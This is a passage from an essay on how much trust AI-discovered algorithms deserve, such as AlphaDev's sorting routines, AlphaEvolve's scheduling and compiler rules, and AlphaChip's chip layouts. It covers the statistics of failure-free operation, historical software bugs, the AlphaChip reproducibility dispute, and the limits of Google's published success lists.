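(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

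*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an algorithm has run n times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That is 0.3% after a thousand uses and 3 in a trillion after a trillion uses. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

Even an upper bound of 3 in a trillion on the failure rate allows an average of three failures a day at a trillion uses a day. In general, a bound of 3/*n* allows an average of three failures in the next *n* uses.

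Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if software has run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it survives a further time *t* is *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). By this formula, software with 54 months of failure-free operation has a 90% chance of lasting another 6 months but only a 50% chance of lasting another 54.

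An observer can be more confident than this only if they already had good reasons to be. Such reasons exist for AlphaDev's small sorts, because anyone can test them on every possible ordering of their input. Most of the confidence in these sorts therefore comes from the tests, and the years of use add very little.

The amount of history needed is usually the main obstacle. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

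Butler and Finelli calculated that, to meet its reliability requirement, an aircraft program handling ten inputs a second would have to fail on fewer than about 2.8 in a million billion of them. A sorting function used a trillion times a day would collect enough failure-free uses to support that figure in about three years. AlphaDev's routines have been in libc++ for longer than that, so by that count they would meet the aircraft requirement. But the count means little unless users notice every failure, the uses are independent, and future inputs resemble past ones.

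### Failures that nobody notices

If users notice only a fraction *d* of failures, the chance of a noticed failure is *pd* per use. A lack of complaints then shows only that *pd* is below 3/*n*, so the bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*nd*). For a trillion uses in a day without a complaint:

| Share of failures noticed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
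| All | 3 in a trillion | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a billion | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 3 million |

The value of *d* depends on the kind of failure. Users notice most crashes, although someone still has to trace them to the library. A wrongly ordered list is much easier to miss. Suppose a program sorts five temperature readings and reports the middle one. If the sort swaps two neighbouring values, the program might report 21.3 degrees instead of 21.2, and nobody is likely to check.

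Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, that cheaper computers have made very long tests feasible. That gives more reason to worry about whether the program that judges the test results can be trusted. Production use usually has no such program, so users judge the results, and most are not looking for sorting errors.

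### Repeated uses and new inputs

Most programs like `std::sort` always give the same output for the same input, so sorting one list a trillion times tests only one list. If a trillion uses come in groups of a million that must all succeed or all fail, they amount to only a million independent tests. The bound then rises from 3 in a trillion to 3 in a million.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the example of an operating system with 100 million hours of failure-free use. Because an operating system keeps state while it runs, a single test lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the timing. If each run lasts a month, 100 million hours is only about 140,000 tests. Almost all of these tests have different inputs, and future runs are unlikely to repeat any of those inputs.

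An argument from operating history works much better for AlphaDev's sorting routines. They keep no state between calls, and ordinary use has probably covered all 541 possible orderings of five numbers, including ties, many times.

New inputs are a bigger problem for most software. Suppose a fraction *q* of future uses will be unlike any that came before. All of those could fail, so the bound on the overall failure rate is roughly 3/*n* + *q*. If one use in a million is new, a program with a trillion successes could still fail about once in every million uses. A longer history would barely lower the bound, because almost all of it comes from *q*.

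Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode that starts when a certain combination of inputs arrives and stops the software from doing its normal job. A customer might study a long and perfect history, then connect equipment that occasionally sends that combination. The software would then fail regularly, even though its inputs were otherwise the same as before.

Engineers may not know all of a program's inputs. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured safety assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. If GPS had always been available before then, the program's operating history could not have revealed the dependence.

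### "Proven in use" in safety engineering

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether past operation is enough to justify using software. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a route called "proven in use" for software that already exists. An annex gives the amount of failure-free operation needed for each of four safety integrity levels. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce these figures for systems that operate continuously:

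| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3 million |
| 2 | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> | 30 million |
| 3 | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> | 300 million |
| 4 | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> | 3 billion |

The last column applies the rule of three to the stricter end of each range. Ladkin and Littlewood use the looser end, so their figures are ten times smaller. To satisfy the annex at the highest level, 10,000 devices would have to run for 34 years without a dangerous failure.

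Ladkin and Littlewood think the annex makes the method look too easy. They report that many developers want to enter their operating hours and read off a safety level. But the calculation is valid only if the developers have detected every failure and the new inputs have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Ladkin (2013) reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that the German national committee considered the standard's criteria inappropriate.

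Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical predictions of software failure. They describe a program that counts its own uses in a 16-bit counter. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next use, when the counter returns to zero. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs perfectly for 35,040 hours and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also point out that running a million copies for an hour each doesn't show that one copy can run for two hours.

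Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions already exclude the counter, because its behaviour depends on earlier uses, so the example is an objection to careless use of the method rather than to the mathematics. Daniels and Tudor have a stronger argument when they doubt that engineers can establish the conditions in practice, as the GPS case suggests. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates because of a lack of confidence in the available methods. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

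Both sides would be strict about software changes. Daniels and Tudor say that the count of failure-free hours must restart after any change, unless the engineers can justify keeping the old data. LLVM's developers have reorganised the code around AlphaDev's routines several times, and a new compiler can turn the same C++ into different instructions. On a strict reading of this rule, the version in use today may have only a few months of history.

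### Old code that was wrong

Java's standard library contained a faulty binary search for about nine years before the fault broke someone's program. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. The library calculated the middle position as (low + high)/2, where low and high are the first and last positions still being searched.

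Java's ordinary integers go up to 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum is too large, so it wraps round to −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, which is not a position in the list, so the program crashes. This can happen only if the list has at least 2<sup>30</sup> elements, or about 1.07 billion.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, admitted writing the faulty code. The same mistake went unnoticed for two decades in a well-known programming textbook, whose author, Jon Bentley, had proved the method correct and tested it. The proof treated the sum as an ordinary whole number, which has no size limit.

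The code worked on all the lists that people had actually searched, so its long history was accurate about those lists. But lists grew, and Bloch writes that a billion elements, inconceivable in the 1980s, was common at Google by 2006. The usual fix is to calculate low + (high − low)/2, which never exceeds high. However, Bloch's first suggested fix for C was not guaranteed to work, and he had to correct it in 2008.

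TimSort had a more complicated fault. Tim Peters designed this sorting method for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. TimSort looks for stretches of a list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It stores the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged. Each length is supposed to be greater than the sum of the next two. The lengths then grow so fast that even an enormous list has few waiting runs, so Java's programmers reserved space for at most 40.

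After adding a run, however, the program checked only the last three lengths. Suppose the stored lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. Since 80 is greater than 45 + 30, the last three lengths now follow the rule and the program stops checking. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which violates the rule. A list that causes enough of these violations leaves more runs waiting than the program has room to store.

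de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, describe how they found the fault while trying to prove that Java's version was correct. The proof failed, so they looked for the reason and constructed a list of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places and crashed the program. Java's developers had already responded to an earlier crash by reserving more space for medium-sized lists, which left the underlying fault in place. The same fault was in Python, Android and two other projects. By the time of the bug report in February 2015, TimSort was in use on billions of devices, according to de Gouw and de Boer.

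Most projects repaired the check, but Java's developers only enlarged the reserved space again. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) then showed that the new maximum of 49 places was also too small, because some lists need 50.

The chance that an ordinary list would crash TimSort was probably negligible, so a very low bound on the failure rate would have been accurate, but it would not have protected users from an attacker who could choose the list. Similarly, until version 14 of LLVM, certain lists made libc++'s `std::sort` take time proportional to the square of their length, and a method for constructing such lists had been public since 1998. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* reports that the safeguard that fixed this was triggered in only one of several thousand sorts at Google and produced no measurable overall speedup. Google's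 real data had rarely caused the slowdown, but an attacker could have caused it deliberately.

### Callers that rely on the old behaviour

A new algorithm can be correct and still break programs that worked with the old one. Kutenin and other Google engineers saw how common this is while preparing to replace the sorting method in libc++ with a faster, human-designed one.

C++ doesn't specify the order in which `std::sort` leaves elements that compare as equal. If a shop sorts its sales by date, for example, two sales from the same day may come out in either order. In practice, a given version of the library always puts the same list in the same order, so programmers start to rely on that order, often without realising it. This is an example of Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright: once software has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever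 its developers promised in the documentation.

To find these cases, the engineers made a test version of the library that shuffles each list before sorting it. A program that relies only on what the C++ standard guarantees will still work, while others may produce different results. Over dozens of runs of all Google's tests, they found a couple of thousand that relied on the order of equal elements.

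Many of these tests compared a program's complete output with a saved copy. When the output changed, only someone who knew the program could say whether the new version was acceptable, so Google couldn't automate the repairs, which took about a year.

Production systems were harder to change than tests. During a staged release, two services might sort the same data with different versions of the library and each calculate a checksum, a short number used to confirm that two copies match. If the versions order equal elements differently, the checksums differ and the services treat good data as damaged. Kutenin warns that this could cause data loss. In a couple of places, the engineers had to keep the old sorting code available while other teams adapted their programs.

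The project also uncovered several hundred bugs, some of them critical. A common cause was an invalid comparison function. `std::sort` requires that no element come before itself, so using "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" is a mistake. The old library sorted up to 30 simple values with insertion sort, which often worked despite this mistake. It partitioned longer lists, using a step that scans the list for as long as the elements come before a chosen value. That step didn't check for the end of the list, because it should stop at an element equal to that value. With an invalid comparison, it may continue past the end and read memory beyond the list.

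A program with this mistake could therefore work on 30 elements and crash on 31. Some programmers had tested their code only on short lists, and all their tests passed.

Users of libc++ outside Google had similar trouble. According to LLVM's change log for March 2023, an optimisation of `std::sort` caused programs with invalid comparisons to read outside their lists, and the project removed the optimisation from LLVM 16. Dionne then added checks that can catch such reads, but they are off by default, and Dionne estimated that 99.9% of users don't turn them on.

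In its original form, AlphaDev's patch could have caused some of these problems, such as swapping two customers with the same name in a list sorted by name. The restriction to simple comparisons, which Dionne had requested for speed, also removed most of this risk. Two equal integers are indistinguishable, so nobody can tell which one comes first. Among floating-point numbers, the one small exception is that zero and negative zero compare as equal but have different bits.

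### Faults that monitoring missed

Companies that watch their systems closely can still overlook wrong results for weeks. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ (2025) reports that the complaints at first seemed to reflect normal variation in performance. The longest fault affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August to 4 September and became worse from 29 August, according to the company's dates, quoted in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025).

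Another of the faults is especially relevant to AI-discovered optimisations. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. On 25 August, Anthropic changed the code that makes this choice, intending to improve it. The change exposed a fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips that affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The models kept running but sometimes chose worse tokens than they should have.

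Anthropic withdrew the change from one model on 4 September. Eight days later it withdrew the change from a second model, after finding that users' complaints matched the fault. It could not reproduce the problem on a third model but withdrew the change there too, as a precaution. The company then replaced the approximate method with an exact one. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, lists it as fully resolved on 17 September.

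The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted its staff took too long to notice the problems. A question to a language model has many acceptable answers, so a monitoring system can't check each answer against a single correct one. In the rule of three, *d* was small here. A compiler fault set off by AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic could be just as hard to spot, because a few slightly wrong numbers may not disrupt a model's training.

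The code that caused Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 had been in production for two weeks. According to Google's incident report, engineers added it on 29 May to the system that checks whether customers' requests are authorised and within their quotas. They released it region by region, as good practice recommends, but it ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, and no region had one during the release. On 12 June, someone added such a policy with blank fields, and it spread around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so the system crashed in every region.

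The staged release had therefore not tested the new code. The number of machines and the two weeks without trouble were irrelevant because the code never ran during the release, and the rule of three needs at least a few uses to give any bound on the failure rate.

### Frequent, visible failures

Operating history is good evidence that noticeable failures are rare on the current workload. If AlphaDev's routines crashed on one list in a billion, sorting a trillion lists a day would cause 1,000 crashes daily, and somebody would probably have traced them to the library within weeks. A fault that affected one list in a million billion would appear about once every three years, and people might well blame it on something else.

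Having many users also helps expose rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A single computer would almost certainly never show such a fault, but a million computers would show it about 200 times a year.

Each remaining fault takes longer to find than the last. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control program in which engineers repaired faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A history in which developers have fixed many faults is therefore weaker evidence than one of the same length with no failures.

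The telephone switches of the American Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. That record was real and useful to anyone planning a telephone network, but it did not rule out a large outage.

Production use also tests things that a proof leaves out. A single search of a long enough list exposed the false assumption in Bentley's proof of binary search. Years of use on real processors are evidence that compilers translate the C++ version of AlphaDev's routines correctly, at least for the lists that people sort.

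The Borg rule's use across Google since 2024 is strong evidence that it doesn't often leave jobs without a machine. The owners of those jobs would complain the same day. Its long use is weaker evidence about small inefficiencies. If the rule wasted an extra 0.1% of capacity on a new type of machine, every job would still run and users would have nothing to report.

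## What outsiders can check

Only Google has the data behind most of the gains it reports from AI-discovered algorithms. The longest public argument about such gains concerns AlphaChip, a Google system that lays out computer chips. Its developers cite its use in Google's own chips as evidence that it works.

A chip design contains macros, which are large components such as blocks of memory, and many more small components called standard cells. Someone has to decide where each macro goes before commercial software places the cells and routes the wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a reinforcement-learning system that places the macros in under six hours and produces layouts that match or beat those of human designers.

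The system places macros on a grid one at a time and receives a reward after placing the last one. The reward is based on rough estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion. The weighted sum of these estimates, called the proxy cost, stands in for the chip's real speed and power, which engineers can calculate accurately only after placing and wiring everything else.

### The developers' case

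Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, list the chips that contain AlphaChip's layouts:

| Date | Chip | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
| October 2022 | Trillium, the sixth TPU generation | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion, a general-purpose processor | 7 |

The TPU dates are for tape-out, when engineers send the final design to the factory. The first date came ten months before *Nature* published the paper.

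Critics suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and matter far more to Google than a paper does. They also say the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip, even after it was outperforming human experts on the measurements. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, published with an addendum to the *Nature* paper in September 2024, reports that MediaTek, an outside chip company, extended the method for its most advanced chips.

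The developers also have evidence comparing AlphaChip with alternatives. In May 2020, Google tested it against human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by final quality without knowing their source, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human experts did.

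If AlphaChip and the first program had been equally good, AlphaChip would have won at least 13 of the 17 decided comparisons only about 2.5% of the time. This is much better evidence of AlphaChip's superiority than the tape-outs are. But Goldie and colleagues published only the scores, and they say the programs' standard licences forbid public comparisons.

A second Google team reproduced the paper's results before the company released the code. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023, reviewed the paper again, and removed the warning a year later. The developers say an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting".

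### The critics' case

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argues in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google's paper left out most of what outsiders would need to check it. The paper gave results for five TPU blocks but did not release the blocks or state the number or sizes of their macros. Google published code seven months later, but some parts were available only as compiled programs, without readable source code. Goldie and colleagues reply that every line of the reinforcement-learning method is public and that the compiled parts are enough to reproduce the results.

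Markov also considers the paper's baselines weak. One was simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Google's version could swap and shift macros, but it could not make two other kinds of change that a stronger version used.

Markov gives several reasons why Google might use AlphaChip for its TPUs even if it isn't the best method. Companies often try out their own tools, and many blocks don't limit a chip's speed, so a mediocre layout there would do little harm. Engineers could also run AlphaChip many times and keep the best result, which would work with annealing too. And the TPU design process included a round of annealing after AlphaChip, so annealing may be partly responsible for the results.

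Markov's article relies mainly on two sets of experiments. A group that included Google employees ran the first set, and Google declined to publish the group's paper because an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote that paper without disclosing it, and that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. The dispute also includes accusations of misconduct, which the *Nature* authors deny. Comparing layouts could not resolve those accusations.

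The second set came from the University of California, San Diego. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues published a first test in 2023, in which annealing and commercial software did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues had strong objections to this test:

- The system had no pre-training, meaning practice on other chips, which they compare to judging a Go program that has never seen a game.
- It had 26 processes collecting experience instead of 512, and half as many graphics processors.
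- Training stopped too early.
- The test designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's used less than 7.

They also complained that the San Diego group had not shared some of the files needed to repeat its tests, despite more than ten requests. So for a while, each side was criticising results it could not rerun.

### The test with Google's trained model

In August 2024 Google released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. The San Diego group used it in a much larger study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. This time they used 256 processes to collect training data, trained for twice as long as recommended, and included 7-nanometre designs. On Google's one public example, their runs of AlphaChip scored slightly better than Google's published result, so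 they had probably set it up correctly.

The group tested three designs in each of three manufacturing technologies, making nine cases. Annealing achieved a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine, and shorter wires in seven. Human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. Its 2019 and 2020 versions gave similar results on the one design used to test both.

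The group also built a larger test case by joining four copies of Google's public design, for a total of 532 macros. They chose this size partly because the addendum mentions production blocks with more than 500 macros.

| Method | Estimated total wire length | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 3.89 m | 189 hours |
| Human layout | 3.83 m | not reported |
| Simulated annealing | 3.42 m | 10 hours |
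| Cadence program | 3.05 m | 5 minutes |

AlphaChip also used far more hardware, including eight graphics processors. A chip with four identical copies is not typical, but every method worked with the same regular structure.

The timing results were less clear. Engineers measure timing by adding up how late signals arrive on all the paths that miss their deadline. Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaChip did better than annealing on this measure in six of nine cases, though their table appears to show five at most. The measure is also noisy. In nine runs on one design, AlphaChip without pre-training had total delays ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, even though three of those runs used the same settings and random seed. Annealing ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds over ten seeds. With this much variation, timing results for five TPU blocks would be weak evidence for any method.

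AlphaChip is trained on a proxy cost rather than the real timing, which the proxy cost predicts poorly. The group ranked 30 layouts of one design by proxy cost and by total delay. The rank correlation was 0.09, so the layout with the lower proxy cost had the better timing in only about 55% of pairs. For wire length, the figure was about 70%. However, the group included only layouts with a fairly low proxy cost, and leaving out bad layouts tends to weaken a correlation. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar cut-off in the 2023 test, and they point out that language models also learn from an imperfect signal, the next word in a text.

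The new study supports the developers on one point. AlphaChip's preparation step used rough component positions from commercial software, and in the 2023 test this information shortened the wires by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues tried leaving it out on a TPU block and found no harm. The San Diego group could run this experiment too, and with the newer code it also found no harm.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

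The tape-outs are good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts can become working chips, because Google's engineers would have discovered a layout that they could not wire or that made the chip too slow. But they manufactured only one layout of each block, so the chips cannot show how another method would have done. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires than those of the company's TPU designers in each generation. That comparison covers only wire length and leaves out annealing and commercial software.

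The San Diego tests are good evidence about the published method on public designs, but weaker evidence about Google's current process, which has changed. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the standard cells during the search. The San Diego group left it out of the main comparison to judge the original claims. AlphaChip may also do better on TPU blocks, which resemble the ones it was trained on.

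AlphaChip may be useful at Google even if the paper's broader claims of superiority are wrong. The blind test suggests that AlphaChip beat the commercial programs on TPU blocks in 2020. Without access to those blocks, nobody outside Google can tell whether a well-made annealing program would have done just as well.

Google could settle much of this by releasing one block from an old TPU, along with AlphaChip's layout, the human layout and the final measurements. If even an old block is too sensitive, an independent team could run the competing methods inside Google and publish all the scores. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and did not get them.

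### Running the Borg rule outside Google

Outsiders can check slightly more about AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, because Google has published the whole formula. Anyone can program it in a few minutes and see how it ranks machines.

Outsiders can even try the rule on real jobs, because Google has released Borg's records from eight clusters for May 2019. To conceal the real capacities, the records give processor and memory sizes as fractions of a reference machine. This doesn't affect the rule, which uses only the job's share of what is free. If a job needs 0.02 units of memory and a machine has 0.08 free, the job's share is a quarter whatever the unit.

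A researcher could replay these jobs with AlphaEvolve's rule and with a standard one, such as always choosing the tightest fit, and measure the stranded resources. If AlphaEvolve's rule stranded clearly fewer, that would be evidence that it is useful beyond the data Google used to find it. A worse result would be harder to interpret, because Google tailored the rule to its later workloads and Borg combines it with other objectives.

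Neither result would confirm the 0.7% gain, which Google measured across its own fleet against an older rule it has not published. For AlphaDev's sorting routines, by contrast, anyone can download the old and new code and read the maintainers' discussion.

### Google's list of May 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues published a list of AlphaEvolve's most significant results so far. It gives each a few sentences at most, and the wording often leaves open whether anyone is using the algorithm. These are the results from Google's own projects:

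| Project | Reported result | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| TPU design | an unusual but efficient circuit | yes, in the next generation's silicon |
| Spanner, Google's large database | 20% less write amplification | implied |
| Compiler strategies | software takes up nearly 9% less storage | not stated |
| Cache replacement | better rules, found in two days instead of months | not stated |
| DNA error correction | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | implied, by the sequencing company PacBio |
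| Quantum circuits | a tenth of the error of earlier circuits | yes, in experiments on Google's Willow chip |
| Electricity grid model | workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | not stated |
| Natural disaster prediction | 5% higher accuracy | not stated |

The general claims are stronger than the individual ones. Novikov and colleagues write that algorithms optimised by AlphaEvolve run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, and that TPU designers use AlphaEvolve regularly. The claim about the circuit in the next TPU comes from Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. It is unclear from the list whether this is the 2025 circuit, for which ordinary design software had found the same saving.

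The Spanner result, a 20% reduction in write amplification, is the most specific, but it needs more context. Write amplification is the amount written to storage for each unit of data a user asked to save. Spanner writes new data to fresh files and later merges them into larger ones, which means writing the same data again. For example, a 20% reduction would lower write amplification from 10 to 8.

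The simplest way for Spanner to write less data is to merge files less often. Reads may then have to search more files, and outdated copies of the data take up space for longer. AlphaEvolve may have found a rule that avoids these problems, but the 20% reduction in writing could also come with slower reads. To judge the result, an outsider would also need figures for read speed and storage space, and the share of Spanner's databases that use the new rule.

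A cache keeps recently used data close at hand, and its replacement rule decides what to discard when the cache is full. The list gives how quickly AlphaEvolve found better replacement rules, but not how much better they are or where they run.

The remaining results come from named customers:

| Customer | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Klarna, financial services | trained a large model twice as fast, and improved its quality |
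| Substrate, chip manufacturing | ran its simulations several times as fast |
| FM Logistic, logistics | 10.4% more efficient routes, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| WPP, advertising | 10% higher accuracy than manual optimisation |
| Schrödinger, drug and materials software | trained and ran its molecular models about four times as fast |

Naming customers adds some credibility to Google's claims. The companies had their own reasons to measure the results, and they can object to false statements and answer questions from journalists or competitors. PacBio and Schrödinger also supplied quotations from named employees. But Google chose which customers to include, and their results are hard to judge without the baselines.

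Outsiders can use FM Logistic's figures to estimate the total length of the routes AlphaEvolve optimised. If the 15,000 km saved each year is 10.4% of the original distance, the routes came to about 144,000 km a year, or roughly 400 km a day. That would be a small part of an international logistics company's operations, so AlphaEvolve was probably optimising one site or one type of route. The gain could still be real and worth having, but it isn't evidence of a 10.4% saving across the company.

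### A fuller account of the compiler work

Outsiders can probably compare one result on the list with a technical account. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), a talk at the LLVM developers' meeting in October, described how AlphaEvolve wrote rules for compilers. The main task was inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. This can shrink a program by removing the call and exposing further simplifications, or enlarge it by repeating the same code in many places, so the compiler needs a rule to decide which calls to replace.

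AlphaEvolve wrote rules in C++, the compiler used each one to build a large program, and the program's size was the rule's score. After a day and a half, the best rule produced a program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. The new rule was also shorter, at 143 lines of code compared with 2,115, and included comments that explained the reasoning behind it.

The evolved rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's production programs by 8.79% on average. This is probably the source of "nearly 9%" in the May 2026 list. But the talk also reported an 8.52% reduction for a neural network that Google already used for the same task in Chrome on phones and other products.

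The size of the saving therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a program takes up 100 MB with the original rule. The neural network would cut it to 91.48 MB and AlphaEvolve's rule to 91.21 MB. AlphaEvolve's rule thus saves almost 9% compared with the original rule, but only about 0.3% compared with the neural network. Chen and colleagues describe the two as on a par. The network was two years old and nobody had retrained it, so a newly trained one might have saved more than AlphaEvolve's rule. As with the Borg rule, one advantage of AlphaEvolve's rule over a neural network is that engineers can read it.

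The talk also reported tasks on which AlphaEvolve did not beat the human-written rules. Its first inlining rule for speed made the compiler Clang 33% slower. The search recovered nearly all of this, but the final rule was still 0.2% slower than the handwritten one. In register allocation, where the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, the search reduced an evolved rule's slowdown on Google's search software from 0.55% to 0.15%. The speakers counted both results as roughly equal to the manual rules.

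The researchers were just as open about unfinished work. In a contest to divide AI models among many chips, AlphaEvolve's solution would have come fourth out of 20 teams. Another rule was 7% better than the manual one according to a formula that estimates cost, but they had not yet tested it in the full compiler. They also said they had not studied how far such searches can go before they stop improving.

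These details can help someone decide where to try AlphaEvolve. Program size can be measured exactly, while speed varies between runs and takes longer to measure. AlphaEvolve did well at reducing program size but only matched people on speed. The May 2026 list mentions the size reduction but not the two speed tasks.

### The missing failures

Google has not published how many problems it has given to AlphaEvolve, how many of them produced nothing useful, or how many evolved algorithms it tried in production and then withdrew. This is normal for a company, and researchers also publish their successes more often than their failures, but it limits what outsiders can conclude from a list of successes.

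Selective reporting can create an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose 20 teams each test an evolved rule that is exactly as good as the old one, and each measurement has a random error of about half a percentage point. The best of the 20 will typically look about 0.9% better. If the company reports only that result, readers will mistake noise for a modest gain. This kind of error could plausibly explain a gain of 1%, but not a much larger effect such as a fourfold speedup.

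A repeat measurement on new data, like Google's for the Borg rule, guards against this for a single rule. Readers still cannot work out the success rate, because ten impressive results could come from 12 projects or from 1,000. If it was 12, another company could reasonably expect AlphaEvolve to help with its next problem, but if it was 1,000, the company should expect to pay for a long search that finds nothing.

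An algorithm might pass its tests and save money for six months, then start doing harm when the workload changes. If Google quietly replaced it, the original announcement would remain online and outsiders would go on counting it as a success. Google has published the number of rollbacks for ECO, its system for making small improvements to its code, so it can release such figures when it wants to.

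Reporting failures can also make a success more convincing. The blind test of AlphaChip is more believable because the developers included five losses and seven ties. Similarly, the compiler talk's speed results make its program-size results easier to trust.

### Outside tests of evolved rules

Researchers outside Google can test the general approach without access to Google's data. Programmers have written open versions of AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, which the speakers at the LLVM meeting planned to use for a public version of their work. These programs work with whichever language model the user chooses.

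In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), Audrey Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve on several problems in computer systems, such as scheduling jobs across cloud regions and ordering database transactions. Some of the evolved algorithms beat the best human designs, running up to five times as fast or halving the cost. The group argues that such problems suit this approach because a program can run each candidate on a fixed workload and measure its performance.

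This is independent evidence that the method can find good algorithms, and it makes Google's reports more plausible. It is only weak evidence that a particular Google rule works as well as reported. Most of the scores also come from simulators and benchmarks, so the evolved algorithms still need to be tested on live systems.

Bin packing is a more direct test of whether evolved rules work elsewhere. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, produced rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. The usual rule puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. FunSearch's rules do this only if the item would fill almost all the space left in that bin, and otherwise usually choose a bin with more room. This avoids leaving small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill.

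The usefulness of a small gap in a bin depends on the sizes of the items still to come. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Kevin Sim, Quentin Renau and Emma Hart tested rules written by language models on a wide range of bin-packing problems. Most of these rules did well only on narrow groups of problems, while simple, well-known rules worked more consistently. The researchers question whether the specialised rules are worth the effort of finding them.

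The Borg rule also favours machines with plenty of room, so it could have the same weakness. Another company should test the rule on its own jobs before copying it, or search for a new one.

Since July 2026, such a company has been able to run AlphaEvolve on problems that Google did not choose, using its own evaluator. A group of customers could supply the missing success rate by listing their problems before they start and publishing every outcome, including searches that found nothing.
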